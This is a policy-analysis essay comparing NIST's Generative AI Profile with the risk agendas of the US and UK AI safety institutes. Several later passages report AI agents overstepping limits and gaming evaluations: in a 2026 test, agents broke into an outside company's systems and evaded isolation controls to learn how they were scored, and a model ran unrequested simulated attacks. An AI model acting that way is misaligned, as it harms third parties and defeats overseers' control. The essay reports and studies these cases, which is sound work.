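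Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules to wait until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. NIST applied a version of this test to weapons risks when it compared language models with search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI bill. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

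Bommasani and 16 co-authors give the most careful version of this rule. They argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. In the meantime, they want research on the marginal risk of each danger and a plan for how governments should respond under different conditions.

People have used the same demand for evidence against the risks that the Profile emphasises. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". NIST cites a good deal of research on that problem. Whether an evidence rule favours covering bias over weapons therefore depends on who decides what counts as evidence and how much is enough.

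### The case against a high threshold

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential, but argue that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the dangers. Companies release some facts and withhold others. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler associations between groups and occupations or character traits may survive the training that removes the insults. A strict rule that only demonstrated risks count could therefore lead an agency to neglect some forms of bias as well as future catastrophes.

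A lack of past accidents may also be poor evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. Evidence of this kind of failure may arrive only when the failure happens, too late to prevent it.

Their third concern is who produces the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more proof while funding work that cast doubt on the harm. Researchers also worry about "information capture", which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes as regulated companies using the volume and complexity of their information to gain control over decisions. NIST faced a mild form of this problem, since one of the studies behind its reassuring account of biological weapons came from OpenAI.

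Casper and colleagues address the lack of evidence by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they go about it, like rules on nutrition labels. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because it produces information. They list 15 process measures, beginning with a government institute that researches AI risks and including registration of advanced models, incident reports and outside risk assessments.

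Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that developers might find the paperwork burdensome. They reply that it's much lighter than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding parts. The second is that reports will lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the reports persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their criticism of Bommasani and colleagues is less convincing. They call the proposed research goals too vague and say existing work arguably meets them already, but a vague goal can still lead to useful research.

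Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, its severity alone doesn't tell a government how much to spend on preventing it. Casper and colleagues' proposal avoids much of this problem, because most of the measures on their list are cheap enough to justify without a probability estimate. It doesn't help a government decide on expensive measures, such as stopping a company from training a model.

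Most of this dispute is about binding law, but the Profile is voluntary. Even Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for policies that commit a government to a great deal, and a paragraph in a voluntary guide commits it to very little. NIST could have included misalignment and deception with a note that the evidence was thin, much as it did with weapons. The best argument for leaving them out is probably that every extra heading makes a guide harder to use, and a hospital buying summarising software in 2024 had little practical use for advice on deceptive AI.

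### What the rule would have missed by 2026

Later research on biology favours the rule. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use a language model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. This result would have given a government that was waiting for proof of the danger no reason to change its mind.

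The trial is a weak basis for complacency, however. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages represent four people with a language model and five without. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% range for the language-model group's success rate of about a fifth to nearly three times the internet group's. The trial also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about newer models or trained scientists.

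In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against CBRN misuse, although it had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to require them. A year later, Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both examples count only slightly against the rule, because they are a developer's judgements about its own products and a precaution is not evidence of harm.

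Precaution looks more justified in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. The two decisions were about seven months apart. An agency that needed a year or two to gather evidence and revise its guidance would have been responding to an outdated generation of models.

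The results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) agree with this. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. NIST could include cyberattacks under its evidence rule because it already had some evidence to cite in 2024. Including them was right, but the rule's weakness was that evidence from 2024 gave little idea of how quickly the danger would grow.

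A later British test is stronger evidence against the rule. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so nobody was hurt, but the finding concerns what a model does without instructions as well as what it can do.

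Something similar had already happened outside a simulation. In August 2026, the research organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about what OpenAI agents did during a cybersecurity test the month before. The agents went outside the test and broke into another company's systems, and they exchanged messages with one another despite controls meant to isolate them. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

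OpenAI published its own report, and the company that the agents attacked had disclosed the break-in, so the basic facts don't depend on METR's interpretation, which a sceptic might discount because METR has roots in the safety community. Two years earlier, NIST had removed a draft warning that mis-specified "goals or rewards" could cause a model "not to operate as intended". That is a fair description of agents that attack an outsider to understand their own scoring.

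It is unclear how much difference the sentence would have made. NIST still suggested in the final text that organisations observe how their systems interact with outside networks, though mainly to address threats to content provenance. A company that applied this advice more broadly might have caught agents like these sooner. NIST's decision was also easier to defend in 2024, when the evidence came from a few laboratory experiments, than it is now. NIST promised to add risks when the evidence supported them, and misaligned behaviour by AI systems now meets that condition even on the strict reading.

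## The safety institutes' agendas set against the twelve risks

According to premise 3, the safety institutes chose narrower agendas than the Profile's. Whether that is true depends on the date, because both the British and American institutes' agendas have changed since 2023. The British government gave its institute broad goals in November 2023 and cut them back in February 2025. The American institute started with a broad mission statement but much narrower guidance, and the Trump administration gave it a new remit in June 2025.

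### The American institute's first plans

The Commerce Department published a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute on 21 May 2024. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the safety institute worked across a "spectrum of risks" that included threats to national security, public safety and individual rights. Individual rights would normally include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the agenda appears broad from this description alone.

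But a mission statement is as easy to write as a heading in the Profile. A month earlier, the department had said the institute's head of AI safety would focus his tests on capabilities of national security concern. The institute's first guidance, released in draft on the same day as the Profile, dealt only with deliberate misuse.

### Whom the misuse guidance addresses

The institute expanded that guidance in a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The draft is mainly for the companies that first develop a "dual-use foundation model". By definition, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), works in a wide range of contexts, and either performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health or could easily be modified to do so.

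This leaves out most of the Profile's readers, such as a hospital that buys its software. NIST includes a short section for everyone else, from cloud providers to the general public. It advises organisations like the hospital to start from whatever the developer tells them about misuse, then focus on safeguards and monitoring.

NIST names three kinds of harm a model could cause: helping someone develop CBRN weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and generating harmful content such as sexual images of children and intimate images of real people without their consent. NIST treats the images as a current harm and weapons as a potential future one, and it asks developers to forecast what a model might do before they train it. It therefore didn't apply the Profile's rule against speculative risks in the same way.

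NIST also says that the guidance does not cover accidents, or every important risk from the models it addresses. For other risks, NIST refers readers to the Profile and to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House document on civil rights and automated systems. The lack of advice on discrimination in 800-1 is therefore weak evidence that the institute thought discrimination unimportant, especially since NIST had published advice on it six months earlier.

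The guidance treats loss of control more oddly. As in the executive order, a model can qualify as dual-use because it could evade human control through deception. But NIST defines misuse as deliberate harm by someone who uses a model. If a model deceived its operators without anyone asking it to, the guidance would apply to the model but would barely cover the incident.

### What 800-1 asks developers to do

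NIST sets seven objectives. Suppose a company plans to train a model that might be unusually good at biology. It would work through them roughly as follows:

1. **Identify the risk.** Before training, the company studies similar models already in use and forecasts what its own will be able to do. It describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete and where the model would help. It then estimates the likelihood and impact of each scenario, counting only the danger that the model adds to tools attackers already have.
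2. **Plan.** The company matches each worrying capability with safeguards, and budgets time and money for them. It also decides what it will do if they turn out to be inadequate.
3. **Protect the model.** It guards the weights against hackers and its own employees, for instance by requiring two people to authorise access. If the model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, the company should develop it only once theft is sufficiently unlikely.
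4. **Measure.** It tests the model's capabilities during and after training, and hires red teams to try to get past the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate.** It compares the remaining risk with what it is willing to accept, and delays or restricts the release if the risk is too high. NIST suggests a margin of safety, because attackers will go on learning how to misuse the model after its release.
6. **Monitor.** After release, the company watches for misuse and pays outsiders who find flaws. It also promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith.
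7. **Disclose.** It publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares verified cases of misuse with other developers and with incident databases.

The fourth objective contains the most useful technical advice. A company could easily make a model look safe by testing it lazily, so NIST asks testers to get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. If a red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker would, the company should compensate by making the task easier or giving the team more access.

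NIST also explains how much a harmless test can show about a dangerous task. The test might measure whether a model can help someone make a safe biological agent with properties similar to a weapon's, or it might cover a single difficult step of a laboratory procedure. If the test is only distantly related to the danger, NIST would use the result only where a large error is acceptable. That standard is another reason to doubt ARIA's television plots as evidence about weapons.

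A company can start with cheap tests that should be easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous capability. A model that passes may still be harmless, since alarming results from simple benchmarks sometimes disappear under more realistic conditions, as NIST warns. The company then has to pay for a better test, perhaps one in which beginners use the model in a real laboratory.

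Even so, 800-1 sets no passing score and no maximum level of acceptable risk. Companies may meet the objectives however they consider appropriate, and may use different practices if these work equally well. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow the whole procedure and still release a model that the institute's staff would have held back.

### A guide that stayed in draft

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and asked for comments by 15 March. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the draft added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. The first is 16 pages long, compared with 21 for the main text. It distinguishes organised violent groups with some funding, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors with little expertise. Its scenarios range from the release of a known infectious agent to the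 design of a new one. It also suggests considering accidents by careless researchers, which the main text excludes.

Like the Profile, the second draft of 800-1 reflects outside advice as well as what the institute's staff wanted. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, commented on the first draft in September 2024 and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

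Five days after NIST released its draft of 800-1, President Trump revoked the executive order that NIST had cited as one basis for the guidance. NIST appears never to have finalised the guidance. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024), in a March 2026 update, still calls it a draft and describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025. The draft is therefore good evidence of what the institute intended to recommend under President Biden, but not of what it stood by later.

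### The British institute before and after its new name

The British agenda was broader at the start. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. They expected its early tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities** meant help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, weapons, persuasion and large disinformation campaigns.
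- **Societal impacts** covered biased output, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological effects and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security** dealt with how easily people could break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights.
- **Loss of control** included a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

The second area overlaps with much of the Profile. The government expected to do part of this work after a model's release, with usage data and incident reports. Its examples of possible research also included ways to check training data for bias and the effects of training models on the output of other AI systems. This last topic is close to the Profile's concern about model collapse.

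Some evidence suggests that the government took societal impacts seriously. In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on them. The trade association techUK (2024) listed them among the four focus areas for testing models before release. Appointing a research director and listing societal impacts as a testing focus are better evidence than a mission statement, but they don't show how much time the institute spent on bias.

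Peter Kyle, then UK Technology Secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as serious risks, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's tasks was to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

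The same press release quotes Kyle saying the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start". These claims are hard to reconcile with the founding document, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four priorities. Perhaps the institute had done so little on bias that dropping it made no practical difference. Ten days after the press release, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) also presented the new name as a better description of the existing focus.

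Outside observers saw a real change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was alarmed by it. The government had planned to build on the work of the institute, a British research organisation, in its tests of societal impacts.

The announcement ruled out only bias and freedom of speech by name. It did not mention privacy, psychological effects or loss of control, but not mentioning a topic is weaker evidence of a lack of interest than ruling it out. The institute evidently kept some interest in loss of control, because in 2026 it measured how often a model carried out attacks that nobody had requested.

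### The American institute under new names

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI's remit still centred on national security. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

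The word "demonstrable" recalls the Profile's requirement that a risk have an existing evidence base. NIST listed twelve risks under that requirement in 2024, while Lutnick used similar language to introduce three examples, all within a frontier-risk agenda. Requiring evidence is therefore compatible with either a broad or a narrow list.

Other parts of CAISI's remit have no equivalent in the Profile. It was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. It was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. These tasks concern commercial and political rivalry as well as safety, so the agenda did not simply become narrower.

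Lutnick also wanted CAISI to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor makes a system misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, as the model in *Sleeper Agents* did. CAISI took up a technical problem that NIST had dropped from the Profile, but focused on foreign developers.

The centre's agenda later expanded to include some of what the Profile had left out. In autumn 2026, the centre issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while a company trains or tests an advanced model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre wrote them with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They give practical advice on loss of control, dealing with AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. The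 recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work.

By then the centre had taken its current name, which refers to "super intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" for now, so Trump's order on the wording gives no reason to think the centre's remit changed.

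It has become harder to check whether the centre's tests match its remit. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer public. The centre also had no permanent leader. Its $10 million annual allocation, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, would not pay for thorough tests of many different risks.

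### Marking the agendas

The table below marks four stated agendas against the twelve risks. The marks follow a simple rule:

- **Central** means that the institute named the risk, or a large part of it, among the harms it planned to test for or give guidance on.
- **Minor** means that the institute mentioned the risk only in passing, as an example or a side condition, or named something that partly overlaps with it.
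- **Absent** means that the institute did not name it, or expressly ruled it out.

The first column draws on the strategic vision and the parts of 800-1 that apply to every kind of misuse. The second draws on the test priorities and research examples in the British founding document. The other two draw on the announcements of February and June 2025.

| Risk | US institute, 2024 to January 2025 | UK institute, November 2023 | UK institute, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
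|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Information Security | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Central | Absent | Central | Absent |
| Information Integrity | Minor | Central | Absent | Minor |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Minor | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Data Privacy | Minor | Central | Absent | Absent |
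| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Minor | Minor | Minor | Absent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Minor | Absent | Absent | Minor |
| Human-AI Configuration | Absent | Minor | Absent | Absent |
| Confabulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Intellectual Property | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Environmental Impacts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *Loss of control (not one of the twelve)* | *Minor* | *Central* | *Absent* | *Minor* |

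Some of the minor marks are generous. The American institute gets one for privacy because 800-1 tells companies to respect it when they monitor users, and one for bias for the reference to individual rights and a mention of discriminatory output in the definition of red teaming. Its mark for information integrity comes from an example about tracking the effects of synthetic content and a suggestion that companies cooperate against AI-enabled fraud. A stricter reader could change all three to absent, which would reduce the number of risks covered in the first column from eight to five.

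### Risks left out and risks treated in more depth

Confabulation, intellectual property and environmental impacts, which are absent from every column, account for 50 of the 430 risk tags in the Profile's tables, or about 12%. Confabulation is the most telling omission because NIST's measurement staff thought it worth its own test in ARIA. It is also among the easiest of the twelve risks to measure, so difficulty of testing can't explain why the institutes left it out.

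The Profile also omits a danger that the British institute's agenda includes, so the agenda is not simply a shorter version of the Profile's list. The institute put loss of control among its first four priorities eight months before NIST published the Profile, which has no heading for it.

The Profile and the safety institutes both named weapons as a risk, but they covered it in different depth. The Profile asks for a test plan without naming any tests, whereas NIST's 800-1 explains how to choose a test, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and what conclusions the result can support.

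The comparison is more even for abusive images. The Profile makes the stricter demand, but the institute described more methods in 800-1. For example, it suggested removing known abusive images from training data, and testing whether a model can make explicit videos of adults as partial evidence of whether it could make them of children. Unlike chemical, biological and cyber misuse, abusive images did not get their own appendix, so the three central marks in the first column do not represent equal attention.

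The Profile gives engineers more detailed guidance on bias than the British institute's founding document, which made bias a priority and promised tests for it but described none.

### How much narrower, and since when

Five of the twelve risks were central to the first British agenda, three to the American institute's, three to the British institute's after it was renamed, and two to CAISI's. The Profile's tags for these central risks make up 56% of all its tags for the first British agenda, 22% for both the American institute and the renamed British one, and 19% for CAISI. Removing the actions on content provenance, which inflate the count for information integrity, changes the shares only to 52%, 25% and 21%. Tags are a poor measure of importance, but these shares show how much of the Profile's advice concerned subjects that an institute made central.

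The British institute's agenda was therefore only moderately narrower than the Profile at first, and broader in one respect. The large reduction came in February 2025, when the institute announced priorities that no longer included bias, privacy or information integrity. It also made abusive images of children a priority in that announcement, so the number of central risks fell by only two.

The American institute described its mission broadly, but from its first guidance in July 2024 it focused on a narrow set of risks and left the others to the Profile. The remit Lutnick later set for it dropped abusive images and the reference to individual rights.

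Premise 3 holds for the American institute throughout, but for the British one only from February 2025. The word "chose" is harder to defend, because ministers announced the two narrowest agendas. The broadest agenda dates from the British institute's foundation. If safety-community staff had been the main cause of narrowness, the British agenda would probably have narrowed as they settled in, before a minister renamed the institute.

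## What explains the difference in priorities

Premise 4 is that safety-community staff are the reason the institutes' agendas differ from the Profile's. The difference could also have arisen because President Biden asked for two different products, because the products had different readers, because NIST split the work between two teams, or because politicians set the priorities. Each explanation implies something different about what should have happened when those staff arrived, when they left, and in countries that hired few people like them.

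### Two assignments in one order

Both assignments are in section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Clause (a)(i)(A) required NIST to develop "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI, and NIST cites that clause on its web page for the Profile. Clause (a)(i)(C) required NIST to launch an initiative on "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity".

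The clause of the executive order that called for the Profile doesn't name any risks. The Profile's breadth came from the framework it accompanies, which already covered fairness, privacy and environmental impact, so leaving them out would have been odd. The order's clause on capabilities points towards cyberattacks and biology. The safety institute existed partly to carry out the U.S. Department of Commerce's duties under the order, and its tests fit the capabilities clause much better than the one behind the Profile. If the mandate explains the difference, any competent staff would have written a long list of risks for the Profile and a short one for the capabilities work.

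The order as a whole was broad. It opens with fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs as well as national security, and its eight guiding principles include workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The White House gave different parts of this agenda to different agencies. In one of the principles, the White House also promised "effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms", which may help explain why provenance takes up so much of the Profile, although the working group had formed four months before the order.

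The sections on powerful models are much more specific. They required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until NIST wrote its own guidance on red-teaming, the companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, use software to influence events, or replicate itself.

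The mandate does not explain everything, because "such as" leaves room for other subjects. The same section called for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models, and NIST's own definition of trustworthiness includes fairness and privacy. The institute could therefore have included discrimination in its first guidance and still followed the order. The order helps explain why the institute listed weapons and cyberattacks, but it is a weaker explanation for why the institute left out nearly everything else.

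### Readers and the division of labour

NIST wrote the Profile for any organisation that uses generative AI, whereas the institute dealt with a handful of developers. Even in March 2026, the institute had formal agreements with only three frontier laboratories, according to NIST. Those companies decide what a model can do, while a hospital or a bank mostly decides how to use it. If readership explains the difference, the same agency should produce a longer list whenever it serves a wider audience.

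NIST's AI consortium offers a small check on this. NIST renamed it in May 2026 and gave it six task groups. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one group would work on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. So a programme for hundreds of organisations covered both weapons and bias, even though the administration had little enthusiasm for work on bias. This evidence is slight, because a task group may do very little, and FedScoop also notes that the consortium had never published records of its meetings or achievements.

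The division of labour inside NIST is a more serious problem for the argument about staff. An office may leave out a topic because another office covers it, even if its own staff care about it. The institute could leave bias and privacy out of its guidance on misuse because colleagues in the same agency had just published advice on them, and it referred readers to that advice. In March 2026 the Information Technology Laboratory still ran NIST GenAI and ARIA, while the institute ran the national security tests.

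NIST also knew from the order that somebody else would produce guidance and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, which may be why the Profile recommends a test plan for highly capable models without naming any tests. A baseline needs two independent attempts at the same task, but here each team may have left things out because of the other. Neither agenda therefore shows what one body would have done if it had been responsible for the whole subject.

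If this explanation is right, a country with only one such body should have given it a long list of priorities. Britain's first agenda is consistent with this.

### Political leadership

Elected governments are entitled to decide what public bodies work on, and these governments disagreed. The Biden administration treated civil rights and national security as parts of the same problem. The Trump administration thought some of that programme burdened industry or could lead to censorship, and preferred to focus on security and competition with China. In Britain, the government that took office in July 2024 wanted its institute to concentrate on crime and security.

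If politicians cause the difference in priorities, agendas should change when ministers make announcements, whoever is on the staff. Both governments' agendas did in 2025. But ministers rarely come up with technical priorities themselves, and their advisers may have come from the safety community or listened to people who did.

### The case for staff

Staff could have shaped the institute's priorities because the order left room for choice. The relevant clause gave only two examples, so somebody had to decide what the institute would do first. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, was to run tests and contribute guidance on how to conduct them and reduce the risks they found. Three months after his appointment was announced, the institute published a draft of this kind of guidance. NIST does not credit him with it, but it would be surprising if he had no part in it.

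Differences in skill may also explain the difference in priorities. In ARIA, NIST's measurement staff tested for access to dangerous information by asking chatbots about television plots. An institute that hired only people with their training might have produced something closer to ARIA, even with the same instructions. On this view, the recruits made the difference because they knew how to do work that would otherwise have been assigned but not done.

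The most ambitious version of the case is that the safety community helped write the order that gave NIST its assignment. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes the evasion of human control by deception, and its reporting rules mention self-replication. Few people outside the community worried about either in 2023. Christiano's organisation had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before OpenAI released the model that March. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which had received large grants from a funder close to effective altruism, had helped draft the order, including the reporting requirements.

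If that report is right, the community had considerable influence on what the government tested. But that influence came through advice to the White House in 2023, before the institute had any staff, and Premise 4 is about the people the institutes hired. If the order had already decided what to test, replacing Christiano with a career scientist would have changed how well the institute did the testing and perhaps little else. The Profile also came from this order, so if the community shaped the order, it had some influence on the supposed baseline too.

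The order's attention to biological weapons is also weak evidence of the safety community's influence, because the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, which were each given separate tasks on them, have long had their own reasons to worry about weapons. The order's mentions of self-replication and deception are stronger evidence, but they take up only a few lines of a very long document.

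If staff were the main cause, the US institute's plans should have narrowed when recruits from the safety community arrived and broadened after they left. Institutes with few such staff should have chosen longer lists of priorities, and security agencies should have shown little interest in testing AI models until someone from the safety community prompted them.

### When the recruits arrived

When the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment in April 2024, cybersecurity and biosecurity had been in the order for almost six months, and his post already focused on national security.

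The institute's next publications do not show a simple narrowing. Its May strategic vision was still broad. Its July draft guidance was much narrower, but it covered weapons and cyberattacks, which the order had named, and harmful images, which are not a particular concern of the safety community.

The scope of the institute's first guidance also weakens the argument about staff, because it covers only deliberate misuse by people. If Christiano, an alignment specialist, had been free to impose his own priorities, we would expect the guidance to say much more about models that act against their operators' wishes. Someone with a different background could have chosen this scope, and may have done so.

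The recruits therefore don't seem to have changed the subjects much, though they probably changed the method. The advice on how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and on how much a harmless substitute can prove, reads like the work of people who had tested frontier models before.

The main weakness of this test is that it has almost no earlier period for comparison. The April appointments came only two months after the first leaders were appointed, and the institute published no plan in between. VentureBeat was already reporting on Christiano's appointment in March, so he may have helped choose the focus of the job before he formally started. Internal drafts from early 2024 could settle this, but NIST has not published any.

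### After they left

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. She came from the White House, so her departure is weak evidence about the safety community. The argument depends most on Christiano, but whether and when he left is harder to establish.

The clearest case is Collin Burns, who became director of CAISI, as the institute was then called, in April 2026 and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, an AI company with close ties to the safety community. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. The White House may therefore have objected to the company more than to the community's ideas.

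His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and MITRE, a research organisation that serves the government, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall resigned in July. A department official suggested that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, took over as acting head. So by mid-2026 the centre's leaders came from engineering and government science.

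The centre's focus stayed the same. In March 2026, before Burns's brief appointment, NIST's presentation listed tests of American and foreign models for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. After Raman took over, *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) described the centre's work in similar terms, including research into whether hostile actors could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons.

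The centre even moved closer to the safety community's main concern. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued practices for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls without being told to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that in these incidents the AI system is the source of the trouble, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyberattack. The agencies don't include cases where an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent is then doing what somebody told it to do.

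The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical equipment without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised payment. They advise companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and to guard against an agent copying its own weights. NIST removed misaligned goals from the Profile in 2024. Two years later, with nobody from the safety community known to be in charge, it published government advice on handling agents that do not follow their instructions.

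New evidence explains some of this. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and by October it was difficult to call the problem speculative. But the subject also reached the centre through the president's staff. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the attack, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people took part. The workshop responded to an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

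The best evidence against premise 4 is that the administration kept the tests. If the recruits had been the main reason for the frontier-risk agenda, their political enemies would have had every reason to drop it along with them. The administration did change what the tests were for. By March 2026, the centre's five stated goals included spreading American AI and tracking competition with China, and none mentioned weapons.

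But the test has several weaknesses. The leaders are only part of the staff, and specialists hired in 2024 may have kept running the evaluations under new directors. The centre also had research agreements with METR, RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so it could get help from people close to the safety community without employing them. Agencies also tend to keep using evaluations they have built, so a programme that recruits started could easily continue after they left.

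It is also uncertain how much the centre now sets its own agenda. The White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity programme launched in July 2026, although NDTV reports that other parts of the Commerce Department participated. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that two White House officials had been invited to help run the centre about six months before October, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. The focus may have survived because politicians wanted it. That would support the explanation based on political leadership, but it would not show what career measurement staff would have chosen.

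### Singapore and Japan

Japan launched its AI safety institute in February 2024, inside a government agency that promotes information technology. That September the institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems, organised around ten topics, including fairness and inclusion, privacy, misinformation, security, explainability and data quality. These topics are much closer to the Profile's than to the American institute's.

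Singapore gave the job to an existing digital trust centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre's priorities included "content assurance", which overlaps with the Profile's focus on where content comes from. In late 2024 the country's media and technology regulator also organised a red-teaming exercise in which people from several Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in language models, a problem NIST would classify as bias.

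Neither institute is known for hiring from the safety community, and both covered subjects the Americans left out. This test gives premise 4 the most support of the four.

However, the other explanations predict the same result. Japan's guide is for businesses that develop or provide AI systems, a much wider readership than a few frontier laboratories. No presidential order had directed either institute towards biosecurity. Neither country had a second team like NIST's to work on bias, and neither is home to the companies that build the most capable models, so an agenda based on testing those models before release would have been hard to carry out. The comparison also relies on an impression of who works at these institutes. A proper test would need a count of their staff by background, which nobody seems to have published.

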